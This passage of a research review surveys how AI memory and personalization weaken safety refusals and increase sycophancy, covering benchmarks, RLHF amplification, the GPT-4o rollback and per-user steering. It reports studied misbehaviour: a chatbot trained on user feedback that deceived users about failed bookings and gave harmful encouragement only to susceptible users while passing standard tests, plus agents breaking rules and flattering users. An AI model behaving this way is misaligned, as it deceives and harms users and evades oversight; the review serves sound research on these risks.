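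Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, and the software loaded every note automatically. The rates therefore don't estimate how often the problem occurs in products, where a system might never retrieve the note about deleting files when the user asks for a payment. Longer histories could still increase the risk, since *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents broke rules more often as harmless memories accumulated. Changing the order of the memories did not remove the effect, which was most strongly associated with broad retrieval and the level of summarization.

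### Keeping memories within their scope

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the stored memories unchanged. Before the model answers, a language model checks the retrieved memories for any that might make the request seem justified. If it finds any, it writes a short reminder not to use personal information to excuse a harmful request, and the software adds it to the context. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose attack success rate without memory was 23.13%. The recall score, from 0 to 100, measures the word overlap between the model's answers to questions about past conversations and the correct answers.

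| Memory system | Attack success rate | Recall score |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.73% → 19.63% | 44.18 → 44.94 |
| MemU | 28.46% → 19.40% | 34.71 → 34.05 |
| A-Mem | 29.66% → 24.14% | 29.95 → 24.38 or 21.16 |

The paper gives two different final scores for A-Mem, so the loss was either 19% or 29%. With MemOS and MemU, recall hardly changed, and attacks succeeded less often than they did without memory. The reminder must therefore add some general caution as well as counteract the memories. That caution might also make the model refuse harmless requests, which the main tests didn't measure. The instructions for writing the reminder make this more likely, because they treat any expression of psychological distress as grounds for refusal. A user who mentions feeling hopeless might be refused when she needs a careful reply.

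Zhang and colleagues intervene before the memories reach the model. Their small network, MemGate, takes the embeddings of a message and a memory and outputs a number from 0 to 1 for each entry in the memory's embedding. The software multiplies the entries by these numbers, recalculates each memory's similarity to the message and ranks the memories again. They trained MemGate on 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a message with one suitable and one unsuitable memory.

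For GPT-4o-mini with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, MemGate cut attack success from 16.8% to 4.4% and raised the recall score from 38.9 to 40.8. It added about a tenth of a second to a typical search. It also helped when traits such as impatience had led agents to choose less careful tool settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such errors in 22.9% of tasks without memory, between 77.1% and 91.4% with memory, and between 25.7% and 28.6% with MemGate. However, MemGate still inserts the k highest-ranked memories, so it could insert an unsuitable one when none is suitable.

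Liang and colleagues suggest improving the notes themselves by recording the task, the occasion and who gave permission. For the user with the worn brakes, the note might read "asked for the cheapest ticket for one trip in May" instead of "always wants the cheapest option". They have not tested this, and their own audit gives reason to doubt it would be enough. Of 599 permission notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Those that a judge rated as relatively narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

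Liang and colleagues also suggest that the software itself could ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. This would protect her even if the model misread the note, but it would bring back some of the interruptions she had asked the agent to stop.

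## Studies of sycophancy with real and simulated users

A memory that weakens refusals does harm only when somebody makes a dangerous request, but sycophancy can affect far more conversations because people often ask an assistant whether they behaved well or whether one of their beliefs is true. *PersistBench* (2026) defines *memory-induced sycophancy* as deferring to a user's stored beliefs or attributes in an answer that should be neutral and factual. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that the belief may be an old one that the user doesn't mention in the current question. She may therefore not realize why the answer agrees with her.

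### Two weeks of real conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues asked 38 students at US colleges to send their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each person's messages in one continuous conversation. Participants sent an average of 90 queries each (range 14 to 277), and their conversations averaged 34,416 tokens. The researchers then gave these histories to several models along with new questions.

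They measured two kinds of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery that protects a user's positive self-image. *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, such as explaining a political issue from the user's side without openly endorsing it.

The test of agreement used ten everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where readers decide whether the poster behaved badly. Readers had blamed the poster in all ten. ChatGPT rewrote the posts as short questions that any student might ask, ending with a version of "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

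Five models answered with no context and with each of three kinds of context: the participant's full history, a memory profile of up to 20 sentences that a model wrote from that history, and unrelated synthetic conversations matched in length to the history. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without context, then the change in percentage points with each kind of context. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

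| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3* | +4.5* | +16.4* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8* | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2* | +11.7* | +45.0* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2* | +24.7* | −6.3 |

These changes are in percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign. The judge scored each answer 0 or 1, so a regression coefficient of 0.450 means a rise of 45 points. Memory profiles therefore took Gemini from 30% to more than 70%. Strictly, the coefficients for histories and profiles apply to participants who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression estimates separately how the other groups differed. Those differences were not significant, and weighting them by the sample's make-up gives an average rise of about 42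 points for Gemini with profiles.

GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of user context in the main analysis. A second analysis, which covered all kinds of context at once, found a significant rise of 5.8 points with profiles. User context therefore affected GPT 5.1 much less than Gemini or Claude, but it may still have had some effect.

The synthetic conversations, which ChatGPT wrote about facts and writing tasks, contained nothing about the participant but still made three models more agreeable. Their effect was about as large as that of the participant's own history in GPT 4.1 Mini, and more than half as large in Gemini. Much of the effect of a real history in those two models may therefore come from having any long conversation in the context. Llama's results are less reliable because the researchers excluded the cases where it wrote nonsense, which were 55% of those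 with synthetic conversations and 38% of those with real ones.

The profiles were short, so length can't explain their effect. But the prompt containing the profile also told the model to base its answer on the user's personality, and the full histories came without that instruction. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the user's history. Consistent with this, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini were not significantly more agreeable towards participants whose personalities they understood better. Giving the model another participant's profile with the same instruction would have tested this more directly.

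The changes in the table are more informative than the starting levels, because the short versions of the scenarios leave out much of the detail behind Reddit's verdicts, so a fair adviser might find no fault. In one scenario the user wants some quiet at home after work, and in another she declines to watch *The Sound of Music* with a friend's family. The judge's labels matched the majority view of three human raters in 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers.

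In the political test, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested government policies on five topics for each participant and GPT 4.1 Mini on five others, with and without the participant's history. Participants rated on a four-point scale how closely each answer matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference. But answers matched a participant's views more closely when the model could infer those views, which it needs to do to mirror someone's politics but not to take their side in a quarrel. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model understood the participant's views very accurately than when it could infer nothing.

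This design is strong because nobody wrote the histories to provoke sycophancy. They covered ordinary matters such as home care, statistics and polite emails. But the study was small, with 38 students and ten disputes, and none of the disputes came from the participants' own lives. Jain and colleagues also had to build their own memory profiles, because companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through the interfaces that researchers use.

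### Random personas and the model's role

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, used 500 invented people instead. They drew each persona's age, education, personality and other traits at random, and GPT-4o turned these traits into a short description. Nine models then answered the same prompts with and without a persona. Because the traits were random, a consistent difference between the two sets of answers is likely to come from having a persona at all, whereas a difference found with a small group of volunteers may come from unusual traits they share.

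The study separates *affective alignment*, which covers tone and emotional support, from *epistemic alignment*, which covers whether the model adopts the user's beliefs or gives up its own position. GPT-4o-mini chose which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the personalized answer, averaged over the nine models. A share of 50% means the persona made no difference.

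| Quality | Personal advice | Moral judgement | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% | – |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% | – |
| Accepting the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% | – |
| Openness to the user's opinion | – | – | 70.4% |

These shares show that personas generally made answers more supportive and more tentative. They are not rates of sycophancy, since a share of 70% could reflect a slight difference that appears in most pairs. With personas, the models also questioned the user's framing of the problem more often when giving personal advice, and became more open to the user's opinion in debates. Personas did not systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions.

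Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role. In their view, an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem, while a peer in a debate uses them to find common ground. The results fit this account but don't establish it, because the advice and debate tests also used different questions and measures. Questioning a user's framing can also be poor judgement, since a model might reinterpret a sensible question through an unrelated personality trait.

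A control on one model, Qwen3 235B, supports the claim that personal information causes the added openness in debates. When the user disagreed with the model, neutral text in place of a persona left the share at 50.0%, while a few demographic facts raised it to 83.5%. In Jain and colleagues' study, synthetic conversations affected Gemini and Llama but not Claude, so the effect of unrelated text may depend on the model.

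Kelley and Riedl also had two copies of Qwen3 235B debate for ten rounds, one defending a position and the other challenging it. Telling the defender about the challenger's persona did not make it give up its position significantly more often. The defender gave up its position more often when the challenger included invented personal experiences in every rebuttal. The researchers kept the rebuttals to a similar length, but a personal experience can also be a new argument, so some of these changes of position may have been reasonable.

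The two studies seem to disagree about moral judgements, although both took disputes from the same Reddit forum. In Kelley and Riedl's tests, personas did not consistently change how models assigned responsibility, while profiles in the other study made three models far less likely to find fault. One likely reason for the difference is that Kelley and Riedl gave the models no instructions about how to use the persona. The models and scoring methods also differed.

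Random personas allow thousands of controlled comparisons, but an invented user has never confided in the assistant or come to rely on it. Kelley and Riedl also warn that real people may take constant validation as agreement, even when the text never endorses their claims.

### What a memory system leaves out

Jain and colleagues found that Claude was far more agreeable when given a short profile than when given the full history it was based on. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with newer models and traced much of it to how memory systems select what to save.

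They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief to an assistant, then asked a model a related question with fixed answer options. Their benchmark, MIST, has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer. They calculated sycophancy as

answers that switch to the user's wrong option / answers that were correct without context.

The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 with the full conversation and with three commercial memory systems.

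| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Memory had a much larger effect on moral judgements than on science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed even more, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

Most of these systems save what the user said and drop the assistant's reply. If the user with the worn brakes once said that brakes can wait, the software might store her opinion without the assistant's warning. To test this, Bensal and colleagues varied the assistant's response to the mistaken belief. On moral dilemmas, the assistant's objection barely changed Mem0's rate, which was 43.7% when the assistant had been supportive and 42.1% when it had objected. Zep keeps more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant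 had objected. When the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate was 6.9%.

The most effective remedy was replacing Mem0's extracted facts with a prose summary of what both speakers had said. This cut sycophancy on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly raised accuracy on questions about past conversations. Warning the model that memories might be mere opinions reduced sycophancy only to 26.5%. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend the summaries for products yet, because their version has no way to reconcile old summaries with new information.

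They also checked how realistic their conversations were, which few simulation studies do. Most of the four raters found the conversation at least partly realistic in 90% of the science samples and 76% of the moral ones, compared with 94% of real chats. But only 38% of the science samples were rated very realistic by at least one rater, compared with 96% of the real chats.

### False facts, values and memories

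Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, studied agents that use personal information too much. Their benchmark gives 20 users long conversation histories and tests for irrelevant personal remarks, repetition and sycophancy. It divides sycophancy into three kinds:

- *Fact-level sycophancy* means accepting a false claim, for example that electric cars produce no emissions under any circumstances.
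- *Value-level sycophancy* means taking the user's side on a moral or social question regardless of the circumstances. One question invites a user who values efficiency to hear that strict automation is always best.
- *Memory-level sycophancy* means confirming something that the user never told the assistant, such as that she studied abroad in Germany.

A language model scored the answers from 0 (fully sycophantic) to 100 (fully resistant). The table shows each model's score without memory, followed by the range of its scores across four memory methods.

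| Model | Fact-level | Value-level | Memory-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 → 37.8–44.4 | 83.4 → 43.4–51.0 | 68.5 → 22.2–26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 → 55.8–62.0 | 87.8 → 56.2–67.0 | 26.4 → 14.0–17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 → 52.1–59.8 | 94.0 → 49.8–60.2 | 36.8 → 16.7–26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 → 40.8–56.9 | 91.8 → 55.4–60.6 | 33.9 → 18.5–25.8 |

All four models confirmed false memories more often with a memory system than without one, though three of them often did so even without one. These memory-level scores are surprising, because access to the records should help a model notice that an event is missing from them.

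OP-Bench's scores can't show how common the problem is, because human reviewers kept a question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate compared with the answer without it. If memory spoiled the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, a benchmark made only of those 100 would suggest that memory nearly always does harm. OP-Bench is better suited to comparing remedies. Those with the largest gains raised overall scores by up to 20%, but often weakened the agents' recall of past conversations, by as much as 8.5%.

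### Factual errors caused by a user's history

A model can also get a fact wrong when the user has never expressed a view on it. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) defines a *personalization-induced hallucination* as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly without the user's information. The researchers gave three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters factual questions, along with a profile of the user or text from past chats. Across four ways of supplying this information, the models answered only 8.8% to 40.4% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell as the researchers included more text from past chats.

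This test was close to a worst case. For each user, Sun and colleagues chose a factual question that resembled the user's past chats but could not be answered from them. In most of the prompts, they told the model to answer from the chat history. A model that followed this instruction could fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

The paper also reports a simulation in which small language models played students and larger ones taught them. Students with a personalized teacher did an average of 10.5% worse on the final question. However, the ordinary teacher was prompted to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation for a beginner, while the personalized teacher was prompted to give a concise answer based on the student's history. This difference in teaching style could explain the result.

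Sun and colleagues' remedy uses activation steering to protect accuracy. A detector reads the activations at one layer and estimates the probability p that the user's history is interfering with a factual answer. The software then changes the activations h′ in one of two ways:

h′ − v, if p is at or above a set threshold,

h′ + γ(p − 0.5)s, if p is below it.

Here v is the change in activations caused by adding the user's history, so subtracting it removes the history's effect at that layer. The vector s points from activations typical of personal answers towards those typical of factual ones, and γ sets the strength. When p is below 0.5, the second formula pushes the model towards using the history.

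In Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved chats, this raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8% to 80.4%, so the model evidently knew many of the answers. Accuracy on questions about the user hardly changed (35.6% to 34.8%). But the factual and personal questions came from different datasets, so the detector may have learned mainly to distinguish those two kinds of question. The experiment didn't test questions that need both facts and personal information, such as a request for the cheapest safe way to deal with worn brakes, which also depends on the user's budget.

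### When reflecting a user's views is reasonable

The definitions of sycophancy in these studies use words such as "excessive" and "inappropriate", so somebody has to decide how much mirroring is too much. In the political test, the models had to explain one policy the government could adopt. Many policies would be legitimate answers, and choosing one that fits the user's values doesn't mislead her, but doing so every time she asked about politics could narrow what she hears. Jain and colleagues suggest that some mirroring of a user's perspective may help in personal advice but be out of place in political discussions.

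Users are also sometimes right when the model is wrong. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, when the user had expressed a correct belief, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer in 72% to 87% of moral dilemmas and 38% to 43% of science questions. A model that ignored its user's beliefs would not make those corrections.

As with refusals, a remembered fact should change an answer only if it is a good reason to change it. If the user with the worn brakes believes that garages exaggerate, the model has a reason to explain the danger more carefully, but the brakes are still just as dangerous.

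## How user-pleasing behaviour can build up: training signals, feedback and a deployed case

Most of the sycophancy studies so far compared a model's answers with and without information about the user at a single moment. Sycophancy could also grow over time, in three ways. A provider can train the model on people's ratings, which changes the weights for everybody. Software can save more of one user's conversations and add them to the context, which changes only that user's answers. Software can also adjust a setting for one user, such as the steering strength, each time she gives feedback. A provider may combine these routes, for example by using both ratings and memory in the same product. Researchers have studied the first two far more than the third.

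### What people's ratings reward

If people like to hear that they are right, training a model on their choices between replies could teach it to flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Himaghna Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) tests this explanation by checking whether raters prefer agreement even when the user is wrong.

The study uses a language model to grade agreement against the validity of the user's claim. The grader first labels the claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A reply counts as *inappropriate agreement* if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader's verdicts matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies.

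Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three sets of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted on pairs of replies, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies, which the researchers split into pairs. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, equally agreeable or less agreeable. The gaps are in percentage points, and the last column counts only inappropriate agreement.

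| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

These results weaken the claim that ratings simply teach flattery. Much of the raters' overall preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Raters who wanted flattery should also have favoured agreement when the user was wrong, but that gap was at most 2.3 points. Raters also tended to reject replies that wrongly challenged a valid claim, so part of their apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being contradicted when they are right.

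There are exceptions. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, a wider margin than for valid factual claims. Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own questions and may want support, while Community Alignment was designed to collect diverse values. What a model learns from ratings therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge.

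The small gaps also understate what a model could learn, because in most pairs the two replies are equal in inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, they differed in only 15.2% of pairs. Within those pairs, raters chose the inappropriately agreeable reply 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and about 50% in Community Alignment. A model learns about agreement mainly from pairs that differ in it, so a 58% to 42% split could still matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on these ratings.

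### How training can enlarge a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight preference among raters can become a large change in a model. If r is the score that the reward model gives a reply, then in the ideal case training makes the reply's new probability proportional to

original probability × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that all replies agreeing with a false claim have one score and all replies correcting it have another. Then

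odds of agreeing after = odds before × e^(β(r_agree − r_correct)).

The split in HH-RLHF gives a rough example. In the standard model of such choices, it corresponds to a score difference of ln(8.8/6.4), or about 0.32. If a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time before training, training on this same rater preference raises the rate to 37% at β = 1 and to 68% at β = 5. A model that starts at 1% would reach only about 5% at β = 5, so a model that rarely agrees with false claims before training has some protection.

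By the same formula, a model becomes less sycophantic if corrections score higher. Shapira and colleagues found that agreement often scored higher in their experiments, and that the scores shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level, so that training otherwise changes the model as intended.

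Language models can also rate replies, following a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics could encourage sycophancy. From 3,602 values, they picked 20, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasized it and one that favoured its opposite. The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric that emphasized social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

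The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric for 1,000 steps. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the rubrics that emphasized a value and 36.93% with their opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was 37.89% with a neutral grader, so emphasizing a value added only about 2 points. The difference between the paired rubrics was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped.

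This is direct evidence of build-up during training, but it comes from a deliberately favourable test on one small model. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions, so the 2.95 points can't serve as an estimate for ordinary rubrics.

### Training on users' own feedback

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its replies, but when a provider trains on ratings from users, the model may have information about the person who will rate its reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that this could lead a model to manipulate and deceive users, several months before ChatGPT had a related problem in public.

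In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was repeatedly trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, a therapy-style chatbot encouraged harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so. A booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings to good news.

In the experiment closest to personalization, only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

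Two remedies worked poorly. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

These experiments show what training on user feedback can produce, but not how often, because the users were simulated and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. The later data from Meta suggest that human raters, on average, prefer inappropriate agreement much less strongly than the susceptible simulated users did.

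But a small average gap could still come from a minority with a strong preference. If 2% of raters always chose inappropriate agreement and the rest had no preference, the gap would be at most 2 points, about the size of the gaps in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change also depends on the scores for each prompt separately. If the prompt identifies a susceptible user, training could change the model's behaviour towards that user without changing it for others. Williams and colleagues expected separate adapters for each user to make the problem worse, but did not test this.

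### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

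The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies.

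Adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings are added to the primary score with a weight of 0.5, the honest reply has the higher total, 1.20 to 1.15. If the weight is 1, the flattering reply does, 1.6 to 1.4.

OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad increase. Later tests, including those by Jain and colleagues with real users' histories, found significant increases in several models, but not all.

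OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused mainly on malicious users. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user trial had gone well.

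The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. A model trained to earn better ratings could do well in such a trial even if its advice had become worse.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when trial results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. It admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

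The rollback shows that a large provider can release a noticeably sycophantic model after favourable user trials. OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the case does not show that ratings alone were responsible. The update also altered one model for everyone, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if each user's ratings adjusted only that user's assistant.

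### Does more context bring more agreement?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the second route, in which the model's weights stay the same but its context changes. Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages that invite agreement with a doubtful or false claim, each written for one of 953 synthetic personas. In one message, a student with three days left before a deadline has built a college essay around an unsupported statistic and asks whether the approach is right.

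Fourteen models answered each message both on its own and after several kinds of context. A profile was one paragraph about a persona, and the longer texts were about 32,000 tokens. The table shows how much inappropriate agreement changed compared with no added context.

| Context before the message | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| A different persona's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
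| Neutral text on maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| The matching persona's conversations | +1.70 |
| A different persona's conversations | +2.2 |
| Matching profile, then neutral text | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then matching conversations | +3.53 |

The matching profile raised the average rate of agreement from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A different persona's profile had almost no effect, so the profile had to fit the message. Another persona's conversations, however, raised agreement slightly more than the matching persona's did.

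More text did not steadily increase agreement. Neutral text slightly reduced it, although unrelated synthetic conversations had increased it in some of Jain and colleagues' tests. Agreement rose by 2.4 points when the matching persona's conversations made up about 10% of the long text and the rest was neutral, by 2.6 points at about 50%, and by 1.7 points at 100%. Long text between the profile and the message also weakened the profile's effect. The content of the context and its position seem to matter more than how much has accumulated.

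In SycoDrift, each model wrote one reply after a fixed context, so no user could respond to a flattering answer and draw out another. Despite its name, the test therefore does not measure drift over time. The effects are probably larger than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote each message to suit its persona. None of the messages contained a valid claim, so the test can't show whether a profile also makes models more likely to accept true claims.

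### Adjusting one user's setting again and again

The third route needs no training run and no extra text. Suppose an assistant has a steering vector that makes it more agreeable, and software changes its strength, α, after each rating. In a toy model of this process,

new α = old α + 0.05 × g,

where g is +1 if the user's rating favours a more agreeable reply and −1 if it favours a less agreeable one. If she favours agreement 55% of the time, the average g is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. Each rating then adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 on average, and 200 ratings add 1.0.

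Each rating changes the strength only slightly, but a small preference for agreement accumulates because nothing pulls the strength back towards zero. Chance also moves the strength, which after 200 ratings would typically be about 0.7 above or below the average result. Even among users with no preference for agreement, about 9% would end up at 1.0 or more by chance. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, and whether a strength of 1.0 is harmful could depend on the vector.

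The simplest ways to stop the drift are to cap α or make it decay. With a cap of 0.5, the average user would reach the limit after 100 ratings. If the software instead reduced α by 2% before each update, α would level off at 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25, where the losses equal the gains.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods in an assistant that offers help without being asked. The assistant keeps a separate steering direction and strength for each of five preferences, such as timing and communication style. A strength grows when the user rejects or ignores a suggestion or gives it a low rating, and shrinks when no recent feedback supports it. Over 500 interactions with simulated users, the researchers saw no clear drift towards too much or too little initiative, and no lasting fall in quality.

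A literature search found no closer study of per-user steering over time, but this one did not measure sycophancy, honesty or refusals. Xuan and colleagues also tested the assistant with 34 people, but each had only ten interactions, and only some had the fully adaptive version. Suppose the user with worn brakes rejected several unwelcome warnings and asked for more encouragement. The system could store that as a preference about style, and its quality score could then improve as its warnings became weaker.

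Drift also depends on whether the software adds up feedback or averages it. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a steering vector from a user's requests for revisions. For each conversation, it subtracts the activations for the model's first reply from those for a later, revised reply, then averages these differences across all conversations. Because of the averaging, the vector doesn't keep growing as conversations accumulate. But a user's recurring wish for the model to agree would remain in the average, while one-off requests would tend to cancel out.

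In tests with 40 simulated users and new topics, the method's best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that would mean winning about 80% of direct comparisons. A language model playing the user judged the responses, so a high rating could reflect behaviour that safeguards should prevent. Wang and colleagues warn that users may favour sycophancy, unwarranted confidence or unsafe content.

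The drift might also stop if the user no longer wants more agreement. In the toy model, if the average preference for agreement fell to zero at a strength of 0.4, α would tend to settle there. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that preferences can change in this way. In the study, 2,028 UK adults talked every weekday for four weeks to an assigned version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had been steered to be more or less relationship-seeking.

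People liked moderately relationship-seeking models best, but the appeal faded with time. On a 100-point scale, participants rated these warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. This supports OpenAI's concern about short-term feedback, since early ratings overstated how much people would like the warmer models later.

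The drift might continue even if the models' appeal faded. Participants with the warmer models also became more attached, and their sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month. A system that adjusted the strength based on ratings might stop increasing it, while one that used how often people returned might continue. Kirk and colleagues kept each participant's strength fixed and did not test for sycophancy, so neither outcome has been observed.

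None of these limits distinguishes a wish for short replies from a wish to hear that worn car brakes are safe. A provider could ignore ratings on replies that correct a false or dangerous claim, though it would first have to identify those replies reliably. It could also test each user's current setting on a fixed set of false claims and refuse any increase in strength that made the assistant accept more of them. This test wouldn't depend on the user's ratings, so it would work even if they kept rewarding agreement.

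## Trials that let users set their own safety limits

Some researchers deliberately change a model's safety limits to suit one user. So far in this report, a safeguard has counted as preserved if it works equally well for everyone, and any loss of refusals has been accidental. One person may want an assistant to leave out violent detail that most people would accept. Another, such as a vaccine researcher asking about a dangerous virus, may need answers that the model refuses by default. These requests carry different risks because the first makes the model stricter and the second makes it more permissive.

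### Removing unwanted content with matched pairs

*Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention* (ICLR 2026) deals with users who want stricter limits. A harmless question, such as one about historical revolutions, can lead to an answer with violent content that some users would rather not read. The paper's main method, paired contrast mean shift (PCMS), steers the model away from such content without retraining it.

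PCMS treats each activation as the sum of the topic, the unwanted content and random noise. Engineers collect pairs of texts on the same topic, one with the unwanted content and one without. They compute a direction much as StyleVector does, by averaging the differences in activations between the paired texts. Taking the differences cancels the topic, and averaging them reduces the noise. While the model writes, the software subtracts this direction, multiplied by α, instead of adding it as StyleVector does.

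Suppose the user with the worn brakes was once in a crash and wants no graphic descriptions of accidents. In a toy model, the first number measures how much a text is about cars and the second measures graphic detail. Two graphic texts about cars are at (5, 6) and (3, 4), and their clean partners are at (5, 2) and (3, 2), so the average difference is (0, 3). With α = 1, subtracting this difference moves an answer about brakes from (5, 5) to (5, 2), which is less graphic but still about cars.

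Now suppose the clean texts are about cooking and average (0, 2). The graphic texts average (4, 5), so the difference is (4, 3). The same answer then becomes (1, 2). The answer is no more graphic than before, but it hardly mentions cars. The average of paired differences always equals the difference between the two averages, so the benefit of pairing comes entirely from matching the topics.

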